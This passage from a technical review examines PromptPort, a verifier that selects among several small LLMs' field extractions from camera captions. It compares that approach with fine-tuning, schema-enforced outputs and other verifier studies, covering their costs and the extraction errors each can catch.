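| Six models with oracle selection | 0.896 | 0.850 |

With the zero-shot prompt, the verifier closes about 96 percent of the gap in F1 between clean-up and oracle selection ((0.890 − 0.745)/(0.896 − 0.745)). With the few-shot prompt, it closes about 95 percent. Kotte reports that the system reaches 99.3 percent of the oracle's F1, but this is a less demanding measure, since clean-up alone reaches 83 percent. The three worked examples in the few-shot prompt lowered every score, although examples usually help.

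The oracle may not be a true upper limit for PromptPort. It picks the best of the values that the models proposed, whereas PromptPort can also write a null that no model proposed, as with the invented shutter speeds. If the oracle could not do this, correct nulls could offset some of the verifier's wrong choices in the score, and 96 percent would overstate how well the verifier chooses.

The test set contains 224,076 fields. PromptPort overrode the base model on 23.4 percent of them and abstained on 8.7 percent. In an average caption, it overrode 1.4 fields and left 0.5 blank. Kotte found that 87.2 percent of the overrides were correct and that 91.3 percent of the abstentions avoided an error. That is roughly 45,700 correct replacements and 6,700 wrong ones, along with 17,800 errors withheld and 1,700 correct values lost. A correct replacement is a gain only if the old value was wrong, and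 Kotte does not report how often it was.

The PromptPort paper also doesn't specify whether a correct null counts as a match in F1. If it does, a system that returned six nulls for the Canon caption would score 0.5, and all the F1 figures would be higher than under a rule that counts only real values. A different rule would probably leave the four stages in the same order but might change the size of the gaps between them.

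### What the ablations leave unclear

In an ablation to find out what each input contributes, Kotte trained one verifier on only the caption and another on only the model's answer. F1 was 0.685 for the caption-only verifier and 0.695 for the answer-only verifier, compared with 0.890 for the verifier given both.

The result for the caption alone is expected, because a verifier that never sees the answers gives every candidate for a field the same score and so cannot choose between them. The result for the answer alone is more informative, because that verifier can still learn that some values are implausible, or that answers of a certain kind usually come from a weak model. These clues helped very little, which suggests that the full verifier does compare the answer with the caption.

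Both scores are below 0.745, the F1 that clean-up achieves without a verifier. Even a useless verifier shouldn't lower F1 this much, because Kotte tuned the thresholds for F1, and with a low enough threshold the system would keep every value from the base model and score 0.745.

One possible explanation is that the ablated systems ran without the clean-up. This is consistent with the caption-only score, which equals the best model's strict-parsing score to three decimals. The comparison with 0.890 would then mix two changes, the missing input and the missing clean-up. Adding the 0.060 gained from clean-up would put the answer-only verifier at roughly 0.755, so the caption would add about 0.135 instead of 0.195. Another possibility is that the ablated verifiers ran on cleaned answers with thresholds tuned for the full verifier, and so blanked or replaced many correct values. The scores would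 then reflect the thresholds more than the inputs. Either way, the verifier probably needs both inputs, but the ablations don't establish how much each contributes.

### Six models, or one

When the verifier overrides a value, the replacement always comes from another model. With a single model and a single answer, the verifier can only keep a value or blank it. The rise from 0.745 to 0.890 therefore measures the combined effect of a verifier and five additional models. Kotte reports no figure for a verifier paired with one model.

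Some arithmetic gives an idea of what the verifier could do alone. Suppose that Gemma-9B's precision and recall after clean-up are both 0.745, which would give the reported F1. A perfect verifier would blank every wrong value and keep every correct one. Precision would rise to 1, recall would stay at 0.745, and F1 would be 2 × 0.745/1.745 = 0.854. A real verifier would do worse, because it would miss some errors and blank some correct values. On this assumption, even a perfect verifier on one model falls short of the 0.890 that PromptPort achieved with six. (The limit would be higher if the model's recall exceeded its precision, as it would if the model invented many values for absent fields.)

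The other question is how well the six models could do without a verifier. The simplest system would use the best model for each field, chosen once on the tuning captions, say Mistral-7B for lenses and Gemma-9B for everything else. Another would take a vote among the models. Kotte tests neither. Voting may well do badly, since three of the six models score below 0.4 after clean-up, but a vote among the best three would be a fair comparison, and so would an LLM judge. Without these comparisons, the 0.145 is an upper estimate of the gain from training the verifier.

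A company that adopted this design would also pay to call six models per caption instead of one, plus the cost of the verifier. The study doesn't test the cheaper alternative of sampling one model six times.

### The extractor that nobody trained

Kotte needed the correct values for 248,964 captions to label the verifier's training data, and the same values could be used to train an extractor. Kotte justifies the verifier by assuming that a company has only API access to the large model and so cannot fine-tune it. But that company could still fine-tune a small open model on its own hardware and stop using the API for this task. The experiment does not include this baseline, although all six of its extractors are open models that could have been fine-tuned.

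The near-oracle result makes the omission more serious. A verifier that almost always recognises the right value in a short caption has learned most of what an extractor must learn, because nearly every correct value appears in the caption in some form. DistilBERT could be trained to mark the words that belong to each field. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) summarises supporting evidence from text classification, where small fine-tuned encoders (the family that includes DistilBERT) tend to beat larger models that are only prompted, given enough labels.

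A similar task at Mastercard gives some idea of what the missing baseline might have scored. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) extracted ten fields, such as merchant name, city and postcode, from the descriptions on card transactions. The median description is 34 characters long, even shorter than most captions. The best model without fine-tuning, Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.758, close to the 0.745 of Gemma-9B on captions. After LoRA fine-tuning on 6,125 examples, it reached 0.966. Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters went from almost zero to 0.87.

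Huang and colleagues used the test set to pick each model's best training checkpoint, which makes their scores slightly optimistic, and their data was transaction descriptions rather than camera captions. Still, they had about one fortieth as many labels as Kotte, and their gain of 0.208 over an untuned model is larger than the 0.145 that PromptPort gained from a verifier and five more models. An extractor fine-tuned on a quarter of a million captions would very likely score at least 0.890.

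The study shows that a verifier can choose well among the answers of models that have not been fine-tuned. It doesn't show whether this is a good substitute for fine-tuning when labels are this plentiful. The case for a verifier is stronger when a company's reviewers have only marked answers right or wrong, or when the commercial model is far better than any model the company could train.

### One domain and no commercial API

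Kotte reports numerical results only for the camera captions, but adds illustrations from three other domains: a laptop description, a prescription and a citation. In the prescription example, a patient takes metformin "twice daily", and the verifier abstains because of an apparent ambiguity between that phrase and "BID", the standard medical abbreviation for twice a day. If the models returned these two forms, both were right, and abstaining lost a correct value. The verifier has one output for each of the six camera fields and none for a drug or a dose, so a new set of fields needs at least a new output layer and new labels. Kotte acknowledges that a wider evaluation is still to come and that the thresholds may need retuning for each domain.

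Captions are also an easy case for a verifier because they are only a sentence or two long, so it never has to search for the evidence for or against a value. In a twenty-page contract, it would first have to find the right passage.

The paper opens with the example of a developer who moves from GPT-4 to Llama to save money, but the experiment includes neither model. The extractors were small models, and even the best was wrong or incomplete on about a quarter of the fields after clean-up. A current commercial model would probably do much better on captions this simple, leaving a verifier fewer and perhaps harder errors to correct. Kotte found that verifiers trained on four of the six models lost little F1 when all six supplied answers, but all six were small, open models.

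### What schema-enforced output removes

Commercial APIs now also do much of the clean-up. The customer supplies a schema, a formal description of the permitted keys and types, and the provider uses constrained decoding to make the model follow it. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes one such system, in which a program converts the schema into a state machine that tracks how much of the JSON the model has written. At every step, the program blocks each token that would lead to invalid output, and the model chooses from the rest. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) works through the example of a code fence, which can't begin an answer because the schema allows no answer that starts with backticks.

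Kotte mentions constrained decoding but says it needs access to the model's internals. That is true of the open-source libraries the paper names, which run alongside the model. But a provider can run the same procedure on its own servers, and OpenAI began doing so in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the output is valid JSON that matches the schema unless the model refuses or the response is cut short. Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025 (Anthropic, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025) and made it generally available in February 2026, a month after Kotte posted the study.

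For six flat fields, this removes all six of PromptPort's types of format failure, with a few exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists refusals, answers that hit the length limit, and values from a fixed list that come back with different capitals. Large schemas can still fail. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents. Turning on the providers' schema modes lowered the share of valid outputs from 51 to 37 percent. The biggest loss was on résumés, where all three providers rejected the 31-field schema, although the models had returned valid JSON in 26 of 42 attempts when the schema was only in the prompt. Limits have since changed, but Anthropic currently allows at most 16 fields per request that accept more than one type, such as "text or null".

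Enforcement does not check whether a value is true. The lens field for the Canon caption has the type "text or null", so enforcement accepts "24–70mm f/2.8" whether or not it is correct. A careless schema can also cause the error. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* explains that every field must be marked as required, so a developer who wants to permit a missing value has to add null as an allowed type. If the developer forgets, the model has to write something for the lens. The same guide warns that outputs "can still contain mistakes", and Google's *Structured outputs* advises developers to validate the values in their own application.

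Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how many wrong values remain. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with the correct one. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4 followed the schema almost every time but got only 82.5 percent of the values exactly right, and the best model reached 83.0 percent. Some of the errors are harmless, such as "United States" where the correct answer is "American". Others would mislead anyone using the data. For example, one model returned "25 to 35" when the meeting it was asked about concerned a product for people aged "15 to 35 years".

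They also switched schema enforcement on for three models reading 115 meeting transcripts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of valid answers rose from 86.0 to 95.6 percent and the share of correct values from 23.7 to 27.0 percent. This looks like an improvement in extraction, but Singh and colleagues give every invalid answer a score of zero. Dividing by the share of valid answers gives the approximate accuracy when the format is right:

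| Model | Values correct among valid answers, schema in prompt only | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.7% | 21.4% |

Enforcement made almost no difference to the values. For GPT-5.4, it unexpectedly lowered the share of valid answers from 86.9 to 80.8 percent. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar outcome for tool calls, in which a model fills in the arguments of a function. A schema raised the share of valid calls from Qwen3-8B by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. The schema changed nothing for Llama and Mistral models whose calls were already valid.

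A company building PromptPort today could get most of the 0.060 gain from clean-up by turning on an API setting, provided its schema is small enough. It would still need a few rules of its own, such as treating "f2.8" and "f/2.8" as the same aperture. The remaining errors are well-formed values that don't match the text.

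## Experiments that compare a verifier with fine-tuning

Kotte did not compare the PromptPort verifier with a fine-tuned model. Other researchers have compared verifiers with fine-tuned models since 2021, mostly on question answering. The verifiers perform better on some tasks and much worse on others.

### School maths problems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI established the method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), using models from the GPT-3 family. They collected 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and used 7,500 for training. They fine-tuned a generator on written solutions, then sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem and labelled each by whether its final answer was right. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For each test problem, the generator produced 100 solutions and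 the system returned the one with the highest verifier score.

When trained on the full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain with a 30-fold increase in model size. However, the computation needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so writing 100 solutions with the small generator and reading them with the small verifier takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution with the large model.

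With small training sets, the verifier did no better than fine-tuning. Cobbe and colleagues think it memorised the right answers to the training problems before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. The same could happen in extraction, because running more extractors over the same captions adds triples but no new captions.

A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which is encouraging for a company that rents the generator and trains the verifier. However, Cobbe and colleagues suspect that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues. Accuracy rose as more solutions were sampled, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell, probably because the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

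They also found that training the generator for longer kept improving its single answers but sharply reduced candidate coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct solution among 100), because the solutions became too alike. They therefore fine-tuned all their generators for only two passes over the data. Since every generator was fine-tuned, the experiment measures what a verifier adds to fine-tuning and doesn't show that a verifier can replace fine-tuning.

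### Medical questions and a paid fine-tuning service

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MedAdapter*, tested a setting closer to that of a company with only API access. They used an unchanged gpt-3.5-turbo to write eight answers with reasoning to each training question, and labeled each answer by comparing it with the known one. The verifier was a 110-million-parameter Longformer, a relative of BERT that can read longer texts. At test time, the system returned the answer that the verifier scored highest out of eight.

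The experiments compare the verifier with gpt-3.5-turbo fine-tuned through Microsoft's Azure service, and with self-consistency, a majority vote over several sampled answers that needs no training. The table gives accuracy in percent, starting with the results where the verifier did best relative to fine-tuning.

| Data set | Unadapted | Vote | Verifier | Fine-tuned | Verifier minus fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
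| MedQA | 61.51 | 67.71 | 68.66 | 63.32 | +5.34 |
| MMLU, medical | 59.75 | 69.81 | 73.58 | 70.55 | +3.03 |
| PubMedQA | 56.00 | 71.60 | 73.40 | 71.40 | +2.00 |
| BioASQ | 84.68 | 87.90 | 93.55 | 95.16 | −1.61 |
| MedMCQA | 49.74 | 56.20 | 59.02 | 61.82 | −2.80 |
| PubHealth | 23.38 | 25.41 | 33.43 | 36.56 | −3.13 |
| MediQA-RQE | 50.00 | 51.30 | 52.61 | 58.08 | −5.47 |
| MedNLI | 66.64 | 69.18 | 75.09 | 91.27 | −16.18 |

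The verifier wins on three data sets and loses on five. Over all eight, it adds 9.7 points on average and fine-tuning adds 12.1. (The abstract gives 10.96 for the verifier. That appears to be a slip, because it is the average one gets by entering the PubHealth gain as 20.05, as the paper's text has it, instead of the 10.05 in its table.)

Some of these margins are only a few questions. The BioASQ percentages are consistent with a test set of 124 questions, so the two methods differ there by two questions. The win on MMLU is probably about five questions. The 5-point win on MedQA and the 16-point loss on MedNLI are too large to dismiss as a few questions.

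### Why the gap varies so much

Shi and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning service may have trained the model badly, because it lets customers set only four options. Another of their experiments supports this. They fully fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model, on their own hardware, and it beat the verifier on all eight data sets, although by less than a point on MedQA, MMLU and BioASQ. But the limited options can't be the whole explanation, because the Azure service raised accuracy on MedNLI by almost 25 points with the same four options.

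Sampling several answers also accounts for part of the verifier's advantage over fine-tuning. On MedQA, voting without any training scored 67.71, which beats fine-tuning. Over the five question-answering sets (the first five in the table), voting gained 8.3 points on average and the verifier 11.3, so sampling and voting alone achieved nearly three-quarters of the verifier's gain. The fine-tuned model was tested without voting, and it would be fairer to compare the verifier with a vote among several of that model's answers.

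MedNLI differs from the exam questions in what a model has to learn. The task is to decide whether a statement follows from a sentence in a patient's record, contradicts it, or does neither. Where one label ends and another begins depends partly on the habits of the people who labelled the data, which fine-tuning can teach the generator. If a generator without fine-tuning applies the labels differently, it will tend to do so in all eight answers, leaving the verifier no correct candidate to choose.

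This is a conjecture that could be tested by measuring oracle selection on the eight answers. The results for gpt-4 fit it, since gpt-4 had more medical knowledge than gpt-3.5-turbo but still had not learned the labellers' conventions. On MedQA, unadapted gpt-4 scored 83.90, 15 points above Shi and colleagues' best result with gpt-3.5-turbo. On MedNLI, it scored 86.77, below the fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo.

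Extraction involves both kinds of error. An extractor might misread an ISO of 400 as 4000, in which case another sample may well be correct. Whether "Canon R5" is an acceptable camera name is a matter of convention, and if the extractor always shortens the name, the verifier will have no better candidate to choose. A sentence in the prompt might fix that error, but a company with many such conventions would have to find them all and write them down.

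The verifier also improved accuracy less when the generator was stronger. With gpt-4, it raised MedQA accuracy by only 0.23 points, to 84.13. The average gain over the eight data sets was 3.3 points, most of which came from PubMedQA and PubHealth. The vote barely improved gpt-4's accuracy on MedQA either, which suggests that its repeated answers mostly agreed.

A company that can fine-tune may still want a verifier. When Shi and colleagues applied one to the fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo, the combination beat either method alone on all eight data sets. It scored an average of 4.4 points higher than fine-tuning alone on question answering and 0.15 points higher on MedNLI. They give no voting result for the fine-tuned model, so it is again uncertain how much of these gains came from the verifier.

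### What eight answers cost

Training the verifier for the five question-answering datasets cost $56 in total, or 15.59 percent of the $360 spent on fine-tuning through Azure. Nearly all of the $56 must have gone to sampling answers from gpt-3.5-turbo for labeling.

Answering the test questions cost $2.29 with plain gpt-3.5-turbo, $17.70 with the verifier and $27.89 with the fine-tuned model. The verifier system cost less than the fine-tuned model but nearly eight times as much as the plain one, because it needs eight answers for each question.

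The verifier's cost advantage over fine-tuning would probably disappear at high volume. Azure charged for hosting the tuned model as well as for each token, which is why fine-tuning cost $3.24 on the small BioASQ test. On MedMCQA, the most expensive test set to run, the verifier cost $10.40 and fine-tuning cost $10.88. As volume grows, the hosting fee matters less and the price per token matters more. A tuned model's tokens cost three times as much as the plain model's, but the verifier uses eight answers from the plain model, which can cost up to eight times as much as one.

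Extraction changes this arithmetic because the input is long and the output short. At the prices Shi and colleagues paid, a plain model cost $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. Suppose an invoice has 2,000 tokens and the JSON answer 100. The cost per thousand invoices, without hosting, would be:

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Plain model, one answer | $2.20 |
| Plain model, eight answers, input billed once | $3.60 |
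| Fine-tuned model, one answer | $6.60 |
| Plain model, eight answers, input billed eight times | $17.60 |

Which method is cheaper depends on whether the provider charges again for the same input. If the eight candidates come from eight different models, each provider charges for the input separately.

### Choosing whole answers or single sentences

Sun and colleagues ran a similar comparison with BBOX-ADAPTER, whose scoring model has 100 to 300 million parameters. In the single-step form, which needs less computation, gpt-3.5-turbo writes several complete answers and the small model picks one, as a verifier does. In the full-step form, gpt-3.5-turbo writes one sentence at a time, the small model scores the partial answers, and the system continues from the best few (three by default). This search can find answers that gpt-3.5-turbo would rarely write in full by itself.

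The table shows accuracy in percent and cost in dollars on two data sets, StrategyQA and GSM8K. Each cost column lists StrategyQA first. StrategyQA contains questions that require unstated reasoning steps, and GSM8K is the set of maths problems from Cobbe and colleagues.

| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K | Average gain | Training cost | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 66.59 | 67.51 | – | – | 0.41 / 1.22 |
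| Single-step | 69.87 | 71.13 | 3.45 | 2.77 / 7.54 | 2.20 / 3.10 |
| Full-step | 71.62 | 74.28 | 5.90 | 3.48 / 11.58 | 5.37 / 12.46 |
| Fine-tuned | 76.86 | 69.94 | 6.35 | 153.00 / 216.50 | 7.50 / 28.30 |

Sun and colleagues calculate that a fine-tuned model costs 42 times as much to train and 6.3 times as much to run as the single-step form. For the full-step form, the ratios are 31 and 1.8. But the full-step form costs ten to thirteen times as much per question as the unadapted model.

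The average gains don't show that the better method varied by data set. Fine-tuning gained 10.3 points on StrategyQA, three times as much as the single-step form of the adapter, but only 2.4 on the maths problems, where both forms of the adapter did better. On two other data sets, the best adapter scored about the same as fine-tuning on science questions (79.4 against 79.0) but much lower on TruthfulQA (83.6 against 95.0), which tests whether answers are true and informative.

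Sun and colleagues also treated Mixtral-8×7B, an open model, as a black box and compared the result with LoRA, which uses the model's weights. On StrategyQA, the unadapted model scored 59.9 percent. An adapter with 100 million parameters raised this to 66.1, and LoRA with the same number of trained parameters raised it to 73.8. With three times as many parameters, LoRA scored 76.0, while the adapter fell slightly to 65.3. At both sizes, LoRA's gain over the unadapted model was more than twice the adapter's.

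Only the single-step form carries over easily to extraction, because an invoice date is a few characters long and has no intermediate sentences to search through. The 3.45-point gain is therefore the more relevant figure.

### Rewriting the answer or adjusting its probabilities

A small model can also rewrite the large model's answer instead of choosing among several. CoBB (2024) trains an open model to correct a black-box model's flawed reasoning. In principle, oracle selection no longer caps accuracy, because the small model can supply a value that no candidate contained.

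A rewriter can also replace a right value with a wrong one in any field. *DICE* (2025) identifies such "mis-correction" as the weakness of earlier methods. To reduce it, DICE trains its small model to reason about the large model's output before answering, and keeps only the training examples in which this reasoning leads to the right answer. A verifier that can only keep or blank a value never introduces a new wrong one. A rewriter that can reliably supply missing values is nearly an extractor itself.

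Other methods adjust the large model's token probabilities. *CombLM* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre, 2023) fine-tuned a small model and trained a small network to blend its probabilities with those of OPT-30B, an open model that the paper treated as a black box. This improved performance by up to 9 percent, with a fine-tuned model 23 times smaller than OPT-30B.

*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, presented by Xie, Wan and colleagues in 2026, builds on proxy-tuning, the grey-box method of shifting a large model's token scores. An existing improvement to proxy-tuning trains the small model using the large model's scores, but this requires a call to the large model for every training example. Xie and colleagues query the large model on about 1 percent of the examples and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the large model's scores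 on the rest and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They call the large model where the uncertainty is high.

The experiments covered 11 sets of classification and question-answering tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the small model and Qwen3-14B as the large one. Average accuracy rose from 84.86 percent for the large model alone to 92.10 for the combination, close to the 92.56 from fully fine-tuning the large model. The method used 1.58 percent of the calls that the earlier version needs. But Qwen3-8B scored 90.81 when fully fine-tuned and used alone, so the large model added only 1.3 points. A large model that was far stronger than the small one might add more, but the method would still need the large model's token scores.

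### A small extractor trained on the same labels

Xie and colleagues' result for the small model alone suggests that the strongest alternative to a verifier is a small open model fine-tuned as the extractor. The experiments from 2021 to 2024 are a poor guide to how the two compare today, because their generators are obsolete, their tasks are mostly question answering, and OpenAI is closing the kind of service that Sun and Shi used as a baseline. In 2026, several groups compared small fine-tuned extractors with large commercial models, but did not add a verifier to either.

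In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues at the insurer John Hancock generated images of bank checks and extracted the payee, amount, date and bank from each. They fine-tuned open models on 2,998 checks and tested every system on another 750.

| System | F1 | Checks with all four fields right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 0.985 | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned | 0.983 | 88.4% |
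| GPT-5 | 0.928 | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not fine-tuned | 0.921 | 50.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.909 | 45.4% |

The commercial models had the most trouble with the date field. They tended to return every string on the check that looked like a date, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones. Patel and colleagues tried five changes to the prompt for GPT-4.1, including an explicit date format and worked examples, but accuracy on dates rose only from about 79 to 81 percent.

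A verifier that scored each date separately could remove the extra ones if the list included the right date. Patel and colleagues report a recall of 0.99 for Claude's dates, which suggests that it nearly always did. But 304 right dates on 750 checks would normally mean a recall of about 0.41, so they seem not to have counted a wrong date as a missed one. So it is unclear how often a verifier would have found the right date in the list. This way of counting would also explain how GPT-5 can have an F1 of 0.928 and still make at least one error on most checks.

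Their second task, extracting 36 fields from insurance application forms, shows more clearly what fine-tuning contributes. Qwen models fine-tuned on 4,000 forms got 92.7 percent of fields right, compared with 76.8 percent for GPT-4.1. Nearly the whole difference came from nine checkbox fields. On the 22 fields of structured text, GPT-4.1 and the one fine-tuned model in that comparison both got about 93 percent right. A company that extracted only those text fields would therefore have gained almost nothing from fine-tuning. On the checkboxes, GPT-4.1 made so many errors that a verifier might have had few correct candidates to choose from.

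The margin is also narrow for contracts. In *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), Olava Extract, a small model trained on legal text, reached an F1 of 0.842 across 26 fields, 0.022 higher than the best frontier model. It led or tied on nine fields and trailed the leader by more than 0.05 on seven. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models with under a billion parameters rival frontier models in relation extraction, the task of finding which people or things in a text are connected and how.

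None of these studies added a verifier to the large model, but the F1 scores allow an estimate of how well one would need to perform. If the best frontier model on contracts has a precision and a recall of 0.82 each, a verifier that blanked 29 percent of the model's wrong values, and no correct ones, would raise F1 to 0.842 and match Olava Extract, which seems achievable.

On the same assumption, a perfect verifier that blanked errors in Mastercard's transaction descriptions could raise the F1 of Huang and colleagues' best untuned model only from 0.758 to 0.862, while fine-tuning raised it to 0.966. An extractor would have to start at 0.934 to reach that score with a perfect verifier. A frontier model would presumably start higher than the 4-billion-parameter model they tested, but it would still have to follow Mastercard's own rules, which fine-tuning teaches from examples. For example,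 text that appears twice in a merchant's name has to move to another field.

Huang and colleagues also report how long training took. Their 23 runs took about 462 hours on a single desktop machine, or 20 hours per run, and checking the intermediate versions took another 195 hours. The company also has to host the finished model, but it pays for one short answer per document instead of eight. However, it needs labels with the correct values, and human experts wrote all of Mastercard's.

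Before fine-tuning, these models' scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.758 with one prompt and 0.654 with another. After fine-tuning, the two prompts gave almost the same result. A company should therefore try several prompts before it trains anything, since a poor prompt can make the gain from a verifier or from fine-tuning look larger than it is. No study seems to have directly compared automatic prompt optimisation with a trained verifier on extraction.

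The small extractor learns only the kind of documents it was trained on. When Patel and colleagues tested their fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen on 400 Indian checks, its F1 fell from 0.983 to 0.593. It gave the date of every check as 06/05/2024, because all its training checks were from 2024. Large models have the advantage when the fields keep changing. *ExStrucTiny* (2026) tested models without fine-tuning on document images with many different schemas, and the best closed model beat the best open one by more than 18 points. A company with one high-volume form and a few thousand labelled examples can probably do without the large model, but one that receives hundreds of kinds of form would first need labels for each.

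## Experiments on which extraction errors a small verifier catches

A company with too few labels to fine-tune an extractor may still have enough to train a verifier. In *SafePassage*, Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained one on 500 human labels, which took about two hours to collect, and about 40,000 labels from GPT-4.1. The verifier detected unsupported values better than GPT-4.1 itself.

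Barrow and colleagues at the company Pattern Data used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to extract information from Canadian decisions on refugee claims. The models had to extract the dates, the date of the decision, the places, the organisations, the judge's name, and whether the hearing was public or private and in person or virtual.

### Making the extractor copy its evidence

In SafePassage, the extractor returns each value with a short passage copied from the document as evidence. The system first checks that the passage appears in the document, and then a verifier checks that the passage supports the value.

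An exact text search would reject too many good passages, because language models correct scanning errors and misspellings, add or drop words, and occasionally translate when they copy text. Even o4-mini, the best extractor of the nine, miscopied about 5 percent of its passages, and Llama 4 Scout miscopied 42 percent. SafePassage therefore uses Smith–Waterman alignment, an algorithm from biology that finds the best-matching stretches of two sequences and tolerates gaps and substitutions. The alignment score is the number of matching characters divided by the length of the aligned stretch. If 31 of 35 characters match, the score is 0.886. The system discards any value whose passage scores below 0.6.

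This threshold is lenient. If a decision gives the date as "june 16, 2013" and the extractor copies "june 19, 2013", 12 of 13 characters match and the passage passes. The verifier can still catch the error because it is given the document's wording, not the extractor's copy. The score also ignores any part of the passage outside the aligned stretch, so an invented passage that shares one phrase with the document can pass. The verifier then receives only the shared phrase, which probably doesn't support the value.

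The verifier is DeBERTaV3, a small encoder already trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text implies another. It takes the aligned passage and a short statement of the value, such as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17", and returns the probability that the passage implies the statement. For the Canon caption, an extractor that invents a 24–70mm f/2.8 lens might copy "at f/2.8" as its evidence. This passes the alignment check because the phrase is in the caption, but the phrase doesn't mention a zoom lens.

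### Five hundred labels against a GPT-4.1 judge

People labelled 1,500 extracted values as supported or unsupported, and Barrow and colleagues used up to 500 of them for training. The table gives the results for detecting unsupported values. Precision is the share of flagged values that were unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported values that the verifier flagged. The false acceptance rate is therefore one minus the recall.

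| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, off the shelf | 0.319 | 0.210 | 0.253 |
| HHEM 2.1, an off-the-shelf hallucination detector | 0.800 | 0.235 | 0.364 |
| DeBERTaV3, 40,000 machine labels | 0.937 | 0.705 | 0.804 |
| DeBERTaV3, 500 human labels | 0.950 | 0.724 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.827 |
| DeBERTaV3, machine labels, then human labels | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.891 |

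The off-the-shelf detectors miss more than three-quarters of the unsupported values, so a company can't just download a verifier for this task. The GPT-4.1 judge produced the machine labels by grading extractions from about 900 further documents. An encoder trained only on these labels has a false acceptance rate of 30 percent, compared with 22 percent for the judge. Further training on the 500 human labels lowers the encoder's rate to 14 percent.

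Barrow and colleagues also repeated the training with 100, 200, 300 and 400 human labels. Starting from the machine labels helped at every size, and the encoder trained this way beat the judge with 200 or more human labels. Annotators working at 250 labels an hour would produce 200 in less than an hour. Without the machine labels, the encoder needed all 500 human labels to roughly match the judge. At $0.002 per judgement, 40,000 machine labels would cost about $80, so most companies could afford both kinds of label.

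The comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because the judge's prompt contained only three worked examples. The judge was also an old model, GPT-4.1, and a current model would probably do better.

Other studies find that small trained encoders do well. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell if a document contains the answer to a question. Fine-tuned encoders were about as accurate as the best large models, at as little as a thousandth of the cost. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared detectors on RAGTruth, a set of nearly 18,000 model answers in which people marked the unsupported words. LettuceDetect, an encoder trained on these annotations, reached an AUROC of 0.840 with 150 million parameters and 0.864 with 396 million. Four language models prompted to act as judges,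 with 3 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.418 and 0.728. But these judges were small and all used the same untuned prompt, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with GPT-4.1.

The trained encoder is also much cheaper to run. On a GPU rented at $0.59 an hour, the SafePassage verifier scores 250 values a second, for less than a ten-thousandth of a cent per value. Barrow and colleagues estimate that the judge costs roughly 2,000 times as much as the encoder, although the prices they quote imply about 3,000 times. Both ratios assume that the GPU is always busy. A company that checks 10,000 values a day would pay $20 a day for the judge, or $14 a day for a GPU rented around the clock but used for only 40 seconds. The company may not need a GPU. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) reports that a DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters ran on a laptop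 at 3.9 checks per second, which is 10,000 in about 43 minutes.

The F1 of 0.891 measures only how well the verifier judges whether a passage supports a value. Each test item contains a field name, a value and a passage, but not the rest of the document. If a decision lists two hearing dates and the extractor returns one, the passage supports it and the verifier should accept it, even if the company needed the other date. By this standard, about 95 percent of o4-mini's values were supported. It returned nine values per document on average, so there was about one unsupported value in every two documents. If the verifier caught 86 percent of these unsupported values, one would remain in every 14 or 15 documents.

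### What the verifier must see

A verifier can catch an error only if its input contains evidence that the extracted value is wrong. The table groups extraction errors by the type of evidence.

| Error | Example | What the verifier must see |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | A 24–70mm f/2.8 lens for the Canon caption | The source text |
| Real value in the wrong field | The claimant's name entered as the judge | The words that give the value its role |
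| Faulty normalisation | "january 17, 2012" entered as 2012-07-17 | The original wording and the format rule |
| Missing value | Null for the aperture, though the caption gives f/2.8 | The whole text |
| Error needing outside knowledge | "Nikon R5" for a caption that says only "R5" | A fact that the text doesn't contain |
| Error in the source | A caption that gives ISO 400 for a photo taken at ISO 4000 | Another record, such as the camera's own data |
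| Disagreement over the labelling convention | "Canon R5" where the label is "Canon EOS R5" | Training labels that follow the same rule |

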